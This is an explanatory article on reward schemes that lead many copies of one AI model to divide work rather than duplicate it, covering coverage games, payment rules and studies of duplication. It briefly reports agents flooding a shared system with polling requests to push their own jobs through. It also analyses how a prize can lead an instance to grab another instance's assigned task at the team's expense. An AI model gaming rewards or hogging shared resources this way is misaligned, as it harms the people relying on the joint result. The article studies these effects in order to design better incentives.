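# Incentive designs that make many instances of one AI model divide labor instead of duplicating it

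## What it means to reward copies of the same model

Developers of large language models often run many copies of one model on the same problem. Each running copy is called an *instance*. Anthropic's research product, for example, uses one instance of its model Claude to lead a search and several more to carry out parts of it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using parallel instances: they finish sooner, together they can process more text than one instance handles well, and they can test several strategies at once on a hard problem. On Anthropic's internal test, the multi-instance product beat a single instance by 90.2% while using 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments used to measure how much work a model does).

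Much of this benefit disappears if the instances all do the same thing. *Duplication* means that two or more instances together add no more to the result than one would have alone. Incentive designs try to reduce it by rewarding instances for doing different work. Most of the theory behind these designs comes from economics and ecology, where people or animals compete for the reward. Copies of one model differ from people and animals in ways that change what a reward can do.

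### Two instances, two bugs

Suppose a program has two bugs. Fixing the first is worth 1 to the program's owner, and fixing the second is worth 0.6. Two instances of one model each choose a bug to fix without seeing the other's choice. The first bug is the obvious choice for an instance working alone, so both choose it. The owner gets a fix worth 1 and a duplicate worth nothing. If each instance had fixed a different bug, the owner would have gained 1.6.

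*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) analyzes this game with any number of players and sites. Its motivating case is a group of animals dispersing over patches of food. The paper measures the group's performance by *coverage*, the total value of the sites that at least one player visits, so a site with five visitors counts once. In the bug example, coverage is 1 when the instances collide and 1.6 when they split. *Team score* is the broader term for whatever measure of the joint result the designer wants to maximize. Here it is coverage, but for a team writing one report it could be the report's quality.

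Since the players cannot talk beforehand, Collet and Korman consider only *symmetric strategies*, meaning one rule, possibly randomized, that every player follows. For copies of a model this is a natural assumption. Say each instance takes the larger bug with probability $p$. At least one of them takes it with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, and at least one takes the smaller bug with probability $1-p^2$. Expected coverage is then

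$$1-(1-p)^2 + 0.6\,(1-p^2) = 0.6 + 2p - 1.6p^2.$$

Always taking the larger bug ($p=1$) gives 1, and a fair coin gives 1.2. The best possible rule, $p=0.625$, gives 1.225, which recovers 0.225 of the 0.6 lost to the collision, a bit more than a third. Collet and Korman also prove that the best symmetric strategy always covers more than $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what a perfectly coordinated group would cover.

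If each instance maximizes its own reward, its choice depends on the reward rule. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no single instance could raise its own reward by changing its choice. Suppose the owner credits each instance with the full value of the bug it fixes, even if the other instance fixed it too. Then it is an equilibrium for both to work on the larger bug, because an instance that switched would earn 0.6 instead of 1. The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable team score divided by the score at the worst equilibrium. Here it is 1.6/1 = 1.6, where 1 would mean no loss. (The *price of stability* is the same ratio at the best equilibrium.) Collet and Korman use a less demanding benchmark, the best symmetric coverage, which would make the ratio 1.225. Other ways of crediting a shared bug lead to other equilibria, some of them much better.

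### How copies differ from workers

The two-bug problem can arise even when the instances aren't selfish. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Both taxis receive the same payoff, 2 if both trips happen and 1 if only one does, so they have the same interests. But because the taxis are interchangeable, they follow the same rule, and the best such rule is to choose a group by tossing a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average instead of 2. This rule is also an equilibrium, because while one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does can raise the average payoff.

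Instances of one model come close to this ideal of interchangeability. They share *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input, whereas two engineers with the same job description would still have different training and habits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists everything that can distinguish one agent from another: its context (the text in front of it), its scaffolding (the software and tools around it) and the underlying model. Anthropic found that when all of these are the same or similar, agents take very similar actions even when they have a great many to choose from. Random sampling adds some variation, because a model normally draws each token from a probability distribution.

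Copies of a model also differ from human workers in what they can do with a reward. A bonus motivates an employee who can spend it later, and a research grant shapes a career. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published principles for its model, points out that instances have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many exist only for a short subtask whose place in the larger job they never learn. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out those principles, acknowledges that Claude's position differs from an employee's in compensation, rights and the sort of consent it has given. An instance that "earns" 1 for a bug usually can't spend it, either now or in a later session, so any effect of the reward has to come about some other way.

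### Breaking the tie

Computer scientists encountered the symmetry problem long before language models. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) presents a result that goes back to Dana Angluin's work of 1980. If processes in a network run the same deterministic code, start in the same state and occupy equivalent positions, they can run in lockstep and their states can remain identical forever, since the same state and input always produce the same next step. The processes can break the symmetry by flipping coins or by using numbered identities, so that the one with the smaller number goes first.

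Both remedies carry over to language models, with complications. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two instances of one model to clear eight targets in ten steps, where a target counted only if exactly one instance chose it. The researchers first set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes the randomness. With identical prompts, the instances completed no episodes because they kept choosing the same target and revising their choices in the same way after each collision. They still completed none when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower", labels that did not specify which targets each should choose.

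More random sampling separates the instances only some of the time. If two instances draw independently from the same distribution over eight targets, they choose different ones with probability at most 7/8, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. To clear all eight targets in the minimum of four steps, they must choose differently four times in a row, with fewer targets left each time, and the probability of that is at most 0.27. Real models may fall well below these bounds, since a model that strongly favors one target will pick it on nearly every draw. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that repeated samples from one model, used as a judge, have error correlations close to 1. That result is about judgments, not choices of task, but it is a reason not to rely on sampling for variety.

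An identifier works much better when a rule connects it to the task. Yuan and colleagues gave each instance a reasoning template in which it works out how the whole team should divide the targets, then takes its own role's share. At a temperature of 0.7, the success rate on targets that the team had to divide was 99.3% with the template, compared with 40.7% for instances with the same role labels and an ordinary reasoning prompt.

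Random draws can also give identical copies distinct identifiers. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained small neural-network agents (not language models) to play the XOR game, in which two players score only if they choose different actions. Each copy drew a random number, all copies saw the numbers, and each copy's rank determined which teammates it attended to. These agents succeeded every time, while agents without the ranking stayed near 50%. The shared ranking matters more than the randomness. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with unstructured randomness in another test, the win rate was zero.

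Instances can also be given looser differences in context than a number or a role, such as a persona. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of instances guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and told them only whether the total was too high or too low. Instances with identical strategies overshoot and undershoot together, so the group succeeds only if its members adjust differently. Giving each instance a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits, produced stable differences between them, but the differences came to serve the group's goal when Riedl also instructed the instances to think about what the others might do.

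### Three routes from reward to behavior

A reward can affect instances of a model through training, the prompt, or the allocation of compute. People call all three "incentives," although they work quite differently.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scored trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a test, a person or another model gives the attempt a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds the model has a new *policy*, its rule for turning inputs into outputs.

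Rewarding copies of the same model adjusts a single policy. Emmons and colleagues describe the common arrangement in which each agent collects its own rewards but the updates go into one shared policy. Patil and colleagues note that an update that improves one agent's strategy therefore changes every other agent's in the same way. Giving instance A a reward of 1 and instance B a reward of 0 does not leave A better off than B, because both run on the same new weights in the next round.

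The reward rule still matters because it determines which habit training puts into the shared weights. In the bug example, if each instance earns the full value of the bug it fixes, the larger bug always scores higher and training pushes $p$ towards 1. If each earns the team score, training pushes $p$ towards 0.625, where expected coverage peaks. Emmons and colleagues prove that when all players share one payoff, any symmetric strategy that no small common change can improve is an equilibrium, so no instance gains by changing its strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can still be unstable if the instances change in opposite directions. At $p=0.625$, shifting one instance slightly towards the larger bug and the other slightly towards the smaller raises coverage. Copies can make that move only if their inputs differ. If their contexts contain the labels A and B, training could teach a single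 set of weights the policy "A takes the larger bug, B the smaller", which earns the full 1.6.

A developer can instead write the reward into the prompt as a score, a bounty or a payoff table. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) used an early, very simple version in which test prompts ended with a promise to tip the model, in amounts from $1 to $1,000, for a perfect response. The model had no way to receive the money. A stated reward changes the model's context but not its weights, so any effect depends on how earlier training taught the model to respond to such statements. Equilibrium analysis predicts the result only to the extent that the model reasons about the game and acts on that reasoning.

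Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested whether models do this. They showed two instances a payoff table, told each that its counterpart was the same model, and asked each to maximize its own reward in a single round without communication. They scored the joint result from −1 (the worst outcome) through 0 (the worst symmetric equilibrium) to 1 (the best outcome). In games that pay the players for choosing different actions, instances of several open-weight models duplicated each other's choices and scored below −0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games.

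That second number is a little puzzling, because two players drawing from one shared distribution should not get much above 0 there. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but their protocol queried the instances as Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger model probably used those labels to divide the actions. If so, its success depended on the labels as well as the stated payoffs.

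**Computing.** The third possibility is to use the reward to determine which instances keep running. A scheduling program, or an *orchestrator* (an instance that splits a problem, hands the parts to other instances and combines their results), can stop some instances, extend others and copy the promising ones. Human organizations can do this only slowly and at some cost, but an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", as Anthropic puts it. Because this kind of reward works by selection, the instances don't need to know it exists.

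Selection can either increase or reduce duplication. Suppose two instances are working on the larger bug and a third on the smaller, but the computing budget covers only two instances. A scheduler that ranks each instance by the value of its bug keeps both instances on the larger one, for a total value of 1. A scheduler that ranks by coverage keeps one instance on each bug, for a total of 1.6.

Once a developer deploys a model, its weights normally stay fixed, and only the prompt and the allocation of computing can still be adjusted. Yuan and colleagues note that methods that break symmetry through training are therefore unavailable to language-model agents that have to coordinate while running. The developer can still record how deployed instances behave and train a later version on the record, but a customer who rents access to the model usually cannot. Behavior learned in earlier training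 persists into deployment and affects how well a prompt works. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would increasingly rely on such learned behavior. At the time, Anthropic's research product used handwritten prompts to set the instances' roles and how many to start, and Epoch AI expected training to teach models to make those decisions themselves.

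## How often identical instances duplicate each other's work

Anthropic ran several experiments in which many instances of Claude worked as equals. In an early version of one test, 30 instances started building a game together at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several instances in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and have each member create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile its own source code. Instances with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

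These are counts of similar choices, which isn't quite the same as duplicated work, since branches with the same name can contain different code. Anthropic also gives no comparison with people doing the same tasks.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that duplicated each other's work while extending libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Each could see the other's finished attempts and notes. Within 13 minutes they had implemented two features twice, and neither second version improved the best score. The first overlap began before either attempt was visible. The second happened even though one agent had claimed the work in a note, because the other would have had to reread that note to learn of the claim.

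*TIDE* (2026) measured the loss more systematically. Its agents looked for unreported problems in an office worker's documents, emails and calendar, with four to six problems hidden among about 100 items. Ten instances of GPT-5 mini working independently scored 27.2 out of 100 for coverage of the problems. A single instance that worked in up to ten rounds and could see its earlier findings scored 65.9. After the first independent instance, each additional one mostly repeated what others had already reported. Removing duplicates or asking for variety did not close the gap, since neither recovers a problem that no instance found. One instance listing everything in a single pass scored 47.9, also higher than the ten independent instances, perhaps because it could see its own list as it wrote. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the independent instances scored higher than the single pass, 18.0 to 13.5.

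Duplication also occurs among people working independently. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page tells reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers regularly report the same such bug to the security team, often on the same day. Willy Tarreau, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), says the team receives five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, and that duplicates now arrive daily. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead maintainer, attributes the "enormous duplication" to people using the same tools. That is plausible, but more reports would produce more duplicates even if people used different tools.

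### How many approaches a group covers

Suppose each of $k$ instances chooses an approach without seeing the others' choices, and picks approach $i$ with probability $p_i$. All of them miss approach $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. If every approach is worth 1, expected coverage is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If nine instances of a model choose independently among four approaches, each picking the model's favorite with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the group covers about 2.8 approaches on average, and an average of 6.3 instances work on the favorite. With equal probabilities, the group covers about 3.7 approaches. Matching that with a 0.7 preference for the favorite would take 22 instances. If the probabilities are 0.97 for the favorite and 0.01 for each alternative, nine instances cover about 1.3 approaches.

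The instances in this calculation are statistically independent. They duplicate each other's work only because they have the same preferences, so a group can waste most of its computing even when no instance copies another.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) derives a similar result for information. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the answer sought and $Z_i$ the output of instance $i$. If the outputs are independent once $X$ and $Y$ are fixed, the new information about $Y$ from instance $i$ is

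$$I(Z_i;Y\mid X)-I(Z_i;Z_{<i}\mid X).$$

Each new output adds the information it would reveal on its own, minus its overlap with all the earlier outputs. When instances reason alike, their outputs overlap heavily, so the group's total information levels off early.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Running more instances usually takes more computing, but JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept the total fixed in *Failing to Explore*. They gave models 48 queries to search for a high value in one of three hidden structures: a curve with one narrow peak among lower hills, a tree whose tempting branches lead to mediocre rewards, or a set of logical conditions on 15 variables. They then divided the 48 queries among two, three or four threads (separate runs of the same model that could not communicate) and kept the best value found.

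Splitting helped in most cases. Average reward fell in only eight of the 90 combinations of model, task and number of threads. The gains varied a lot, as these examples show (1 is the maximum reward):

| Model and task | 1 thread | 2 threads | 3 threads | 4 threads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, curve | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, tree | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, conditions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
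| Qwen3-4B, tree | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Splitting 48 queries across separate threads can't beat the best single-thread strategy, because one thread can ask everything the separate threads would have asked. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove this for all three tasks. The models still gained from splitting because their single-thread strategies were poor. On the curve, for example, a model often settled on an early hill and spent its remaining queries nearby. A new thread starts without that history and may land somewhere better.

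Let $q(x)$ be the probability that one thread succeeds with budget $x$. Splitting the budget among $p$ threads pays when

$$1-\left(1-q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x).$$

JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that whenever the chance of success follows a power law with diminishing returns, splitting the budget across shorter runs helps below some threshold budget and not above it. For example, if the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget, a run with a quarter of the budget is half as likely to succeed. When a full-length run succeeds 10% of the time, four of these short runs succeed at least once 18.5% of the time. When the full-length run succeeds 95% of the time, the four short runs succeed at least once only 92% of the time.

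Splitting can also fail because short runs don't search deeply enough to find anything, or because every thread starts with the same guess and makes the same mistake. The gains show that restarting worked better than persisting, but the experiment didn't measure how often threads repeated one another's queries, so the threads may still have duplicated a good deal of work.

### Similar answers and similar ideas

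Most of the large-scale data measure how similar texts are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair, so mixing models may add less variety than one would hope.

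Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 implies less duplication than it seems to. Responses to the same request that express different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic and a format, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither team has a usable human baseline.

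Counting how often each idea appears comes closer to measuring the probabilities $p_i$. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, and the rest were spread over many rarer comparisons. This is the lopsided distribution in the coverage calculation, with one large probability and a tail of small ones. Extra instances will eventually produce the rarer comparisons, but most of their responses will repeat the river.

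### Competing for the same resource

Instances can also get in each other's way by trying to use the same resource at the same time. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, the agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about one accepted job per 20,500 requests.

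Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simpler version. In each round, every agent chooses whether to request one unit of a limited resource. Agents that request are rewarded if total requests stay within capacity; otherwise, those that hold back are rewarded. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that tossed fair coins would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

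Mori and Johnson attribute the overload to similar reasoning that synchronizes the agents' decisions, but their data suggest that in at least some runs a shared bias towards requesting was enough to cause it. Three agents with an "optimist" personality prompt overloaded a one-unit system in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents that each made a request 80% of the time would produce about the same figure. The comparison of model sizes is also weak because the runs differed in personality prompts and in how they added randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge.

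In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a follow-up with seven agents running very small models, Johnson (2026) found that mixing models and letting them learn reduced overload when capacity exceeded roughly half the number of agents, but increased it when capacity was scarcer. The "identical" agents used for comparison made requests independently at random, at a rate matched to capacity. The result therefore suggests that well-calibrated randomness works better than diversity when capacity is scarce, but it is weak evidence of how real copies behave.

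### Why instances converge

The best-supported cause of this duplication is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the published training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and estimated how many effectively different outputs each set contained. The number fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished assistants, and to 1.3 on one set of school math problems.

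The stage at which the models lost diversity depended on the training data. The reasoning version of Olmo lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned to imitate worked solutions from two other models. The ordinary assistant version, which learned from more varied examples, lost 38% at that stage and another 23 points in preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. But *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity. In that study, reasoning paths trained to run in parallel became paraphrases of each other.

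Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the drop is harmful. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct outputs on a test of following instructions, but just 38% on a set of programming problems. They measured finished answers, so their results are indirect evidence about which bug or hypothesis an instance would pick to work on.

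The narrowing may occur because people who rate responses prefer familiar ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes this preference as a root cause in its review of earlier work. Telling a trained model to choose at random may not undo the effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that such models can state the right probabilities and still fail to draw from them.

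Identical prompts also contribute to duplication, though the evidence is less direct. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that asked for something most language models would not write. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many responses could not be classified. Every instance received the same rewording, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of giving each a different prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, role labels worked only alongside a rule for dividing the targets, which suggests that differences between prompts have to bear on what each instance chooses.

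*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests the effect of acting simultaneously with the "dining philosophers" problem, in which five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all take the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. Five instances of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of episodes when they acted simultaneously and in none when they took turns. One round of messages before each simultaneous action lowered the rate only to 86.7%, while three rounds lowered it to zero.

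Taking turns doesn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck 55% of the time when acting simultaneously and 60% when acting in turn, apparently because it waited too often. Still, the Gemini result is consistent with the libexpat case, where the first duplicate began before either agent could see the other's attempt. Anthropic's branch names are also consistent with it, but Anthropic reports no matching run with staggered starts.

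### Whether newer models duplicate less

The evidence on whether newer models duplicate less work is mixed, and none of these experiments measured the rate of duplicated work across model generations. In the older responses that Jiang and colleagues collected, 90.2% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river, compared with 80.5% in Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set. The prompts differed slightly, and the older models were all open-weight while the newer ones came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so age may not explain the drop. In the newer set, responses from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805.

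Anthropic's game-building tests show clearer progress, though in reducing conflicts between instances rather than duplication. In groups of 80 instances, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each instance kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 also merged most of its changes, even though its instances worked on files that others had written. Having fewer conflicts doesn't necessarily mean less duplication, because two instances can write the same feature in separate files.

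Newer models seem better at using whatever distinguishes one instance from another, as GPT-5.6 Luna probably did with its player labels in Sinishaw and colleagues' games. Without such differences or any communication, two instances choose the same approach with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model chooses approach $i$. A more capable model lowers this probability only if it spreads its choices more evenly.

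## Paying copies that choose the same task

When instances cannot communicate and nothing tells them apart, a designer can still influence how often each of them picks each task. Collet and Korman study how payment does this in the simplest case. Each of $k$ identical players chooses one task from a list, once, without seeing the others' choices. Task $x$ is worth $f(x)$ to the group, and every player knows these values. If $\ell$ players choose task $x$, each of them receives

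$$f(x)\,C(\ell).$$

Here $C(1)=1$, so a player who is alone on a task gets its full value, and $C(\ell)$ never rises as more players join. The designer can change how much a collision reduces each player's reward, but not the value of the tasks.

Under *full pay*, $C(\ell)=1$ and each player on a task gets its whole value. Under the *equal-share rule*, $C(\ell)=1/\ell$ and the players on a task split its value equally. Under the *exclusive rule*, a player is paid only if nobody else chose the same task, so $C(\ell)=0$ whenever $\ell$ is 2 or more. Collet and Korman compare this last rule to the Judgment of Solomon.

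### The two-bug game under each rule

In the earlier example of two bugs worth 1 and 0.6, let $p$ be the probability that the other instance takes the one worth 1. If instances randomize at equilibrium, both bugs must give the same average reward. Otherwise an instance would do better by always taking the bug with the higher average reward.

With full pay, both instances take the larger bug, as before, and coverage is 1.

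With equal shares, an instance that chooses the larger bug earns 1 if it is alone on it and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of $1-0.5p$. An instance that chooses the smaller bug earns an average of $0.6p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.3p$. The two averages are equal at $p=0.875$, where expected coverage is 1.125.

Under the exclusive rule, a copy earns $1-p$ on average for choosing the larger bug and $0.6p$ for choosing the smaller. The two are equal at $p=0.625$, which also maximizes coverage, at 1.225.

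| Rule | Pay to each if both take the larger bug | Probability of taking the larger bug | Expected coverage | Price of anarchy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.42 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 0.625 | 1.225 | 1.31 |

The equal-share and exclusive rules also have an equilibrium in which each instance takes a different bug, for coverage of 1.6. An instance that switched from the smaller bug to the larger one would earn 0.5 under the equal-share rule or nothing under the exclusive rule, instead of 0.6. The table shows only symmetric equilibria because identical instances have no way to settle which of them takes which bug.

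The equal-share rule stops helping when the values are far apart. If the smaller bug were worth 0.4, half of the larger one would still be worth more, and both instances would take the larger bug, as they do with full pay. Under the exclusive rule, each instance would choose the smaller bug 29% of the time, which would raise coverage from 1 to 1.11. Full pay does worst when there are many tasks of almost equal value. All $k$ instances then choose the one that is slightly better, and the group covers about $1/k$ of what it could.

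### Why paying nothing for a collision works best

An instance that chooses task $x$ under the exclusive rule earns $f(x)$ if the other $k-1$ instances all choose something else. If each of them picks $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its expected pay is

$$f(x)\,(1-p(x))^{k-1}.$$

Expected coverage is $\sum_x f(x)\left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right]$. A small increase in $p(x)$ raises it at the rate $k\,f(x)(1-p(x))^{k-1}$, which is $k$ times the expected pay. Expected pay is therefore proportional to what the group would gain from visiting the task slightly more often. In a single round, the exclusive payment equals the instance's marginal contribution to coverage. At equilibrium every task in use pays the same and no unused task pays more, so shifting a little probability from one task to another cannot raise coverage. Each further increase in $p(x)$ adds less than the one before, so no other strategy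 gives higher coverage.

Collet and Korman also prove that this symmetric equilibrium is the only one. A task's expected pay falls as more copies choose it. If two symmetric equilibria had different pay, the better-paid one would have to give every task it used a lower probability than the other did, so its probabilities would add up to less than 1.

The equilibrium has an explicit formula. For tasks worth visiting at all,

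$$p(x)=1-\frac{\alpha}{f(x)^{1/(k-1)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Expected pay is then $\alpha^{k-1}$, and tasks worth less than that get no visitors. In the two-bug game expected pay is 0.375, so both instances would ignore a third bug worth 0.3. With three instances, expected pay on the first two bugs would drop to 0.19, and the third bug would become worth trying.

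No other choice of $C$ gives the best symmetric coverage for all task values. In the two-bug game, suppose each instance gets a fraction $c$ of a bug's value when both choose it. If $c$ is below 0.6, the equilibrium probability of taking the larger bug is

$$p=\frac{1-0.6c}{1.6\,(1-c)},$$

and this equals 0.625 only at $c=0$. The general proof works in a similar way, by showing that any other rule can match the best strategy for only a few task values at once. If all tasks are worth the same, though, the choice matters much less. Every rule that cuts pay after a collision then leads instances to choose uniformly, which is also the best they can do.

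Fining instances that collide spreads them too much. If the fine equals the bug's value ($c=-1$), instances choose either bug with equal probability, and coverage falls to 1.2. As the fine grows, $p$ falls towards 0.375. Most instances then go to the smaller bug, because the fine there is smaller, and coverage drops towards 1.125, no better than with equal shares. A fine treats a duplicate as a loss to the owner, when it is actually worth zero. Collet and Korman's plots for a second site worth 0.3 or 0.5 also peak at the exclusive rule.

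Even the best symmetric strategy can fall well short of the value of assigning each instance its own task. Collet and Korman's guarantee of more than $1-1/e$ of that value comes from a simple strategy in which each of the $k$ instances picks uniformly among the $k$ most valuable tasks. All of them miss a given task with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, which is always below $1/e$, and the best strategy does at least as well as this one. The guarantee is 75% for two instances, 70% for three and 65% for ten. If there are exactly $k$ tasks of equal value, choosing uniformly is the best symmetric strategy, so no payment rule can recover the remaining value. Recovering it requires labels, messages or someone to hand out the tasks.

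### When one policy receives all the rewards

The equilibrium calculation assumes that each instance improves its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Copies that share weights all change together during training, so the outcome also depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit to each choice.

If the algorithm credits each choice with the payment that instance received, the policy moves towards the equilibria above, which are 0.625 under the exclusive rule and 0.875 with equal shares. If it instead credits every choice with the *total* paid to the group, the ranking of the two rules reverses. Under the exclusive rule, the total is 1.6 when the instances split and 0 when they collide. A split is most likely at $p=0.5$, so training moves towards that value, where coverage is 1.2. With equal shares, the designer pays the value of each covered bug exactly once, so the total always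 equals coverage and training moves towards 0.625.

The same reversal could occur in a deployed model. An instance that expects its copies to reason the same way might choose the strategy that earns the highest reward when all of them follow it. Under the exclusive rule, it would then toss a fair coin. The theorem favoring that rule applies to instances that take the others' strategies as given.

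A version of these payments already appears in training. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that groups a model's attempts at a problem by strategy and multiplies each attempt's training signal by $1/\ell^{a}$, where $\ell$ is the number of attempts in its group and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $a=0$ corresponds to full pay and $a=1$ to equal shares, so the method is never as harsh as the exclusive rule. The correspondence is loose because the method compares each attempt's score with the average of all the attempts before applying the weight.

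### Searching over several rounds

Instances testing hypotheses usually get more than one try. *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) extends the game to multiple rounds. A treasure lies in one of many boxes, and the searchers know how likely each box is to hold it. Each of $k$ searchers opens one box per round for $T$ rounds, without learning what the others have opened. The team score is the probability that somebody finds the treasure. Only those who find it first can earn a reward, and under the exclusive rule a searcher earns it only if nobody else finds the treasure in the same round.

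Korman and Rodeh measure the outcome against a fully coordinated search, a stricter benchmark than the best symmetric strategy. For any number of rounds, the exclusive rule's price of anarchy in the worst case is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-1/k)^k}.$$

This ratio is 4/3 for two searchers and 1.42 for three, and it approaches 1.58 as the number of searchers grows. In the worst case, there are $kT$ equally likely boxes, and a coordinated team opens all of them. Without coordination, each searcher opens a given box with probability $1/k$, so all $k$ searchers miss it with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, as in the one-round bound.

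No rule that pays every searcher by the same formula can guarantee a higher success probability at equilibrium than the exclusive rule. Any such rule has a symmetric equilibrium, and the exclusive rule's symmetric equilibrium has the highest success probability of any symmetric strategy. Korman and Rodeh also prove that the exclusive rule has no worse equilibrium.

With several rounds, however, assigning the boxes in advance is generally no longer an equilibrium. Suppose two searchers have two rounds and four boxes, which hold the treasure with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the obvious plan, searcher A opens box 1 and then box 3, while searcher B opens box 2 and then box 4. The team is certain to find the treasure, and B finds it with probability 0.4. But B can raise its own chance to 0.5 by opening box 3 in the first round, before A does, and box 2 in the second, since A doesn't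 plan to open it. Nobody then opens box 4, so the team's chance falls from 1 to 0.9.

In a single round, B would gain nothing by choosing A's box, because a collision pays nothing. Over several rounds, B can arrive first and collect the full reward for a box that A would have opened anyway, so the exclusive payment no longer equals what B adds to the team's result.

Sometimes no fixed plan is stable, as when two searchers, A and B, have two rounds to search three equally likely boxes. If A opens box 1 and then box 2, B's best reply is to open box 2 and then box 3. A would then rather open box 3 and then box 1, which would make B want to change plans too. Korman and Rodeh recommend symmetric random strategies, which are fair and simple and can keep working when some searchers crash.

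The example is a reason not to assign hypotheses to instances of a model while also offering a prize for the first correct answer. An instance that responds to the prize has a reason to test another instance's hypothesis early and leave its own least promising one for last.

### Task values and collisions in practice

Both games assume that players know what the tasks are worth, but an instance choosing a bug has only an estimate, and copies are likely to make the same error. Suppose both instances think the smaller bug is worth 0.2 when it is worth 0.6. Under the exclusive rule they each take the larger bug with probability 0.83, and true coverage is 1.16. With equal shares they both take the larger bug, and coverage is 1. In this example the exclusive rule also tolerates the error better. Training on real payments could correct such estimates for kinds of task that recur, but an instance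 that only reads about the payoff in a prompt still has to guess the values.

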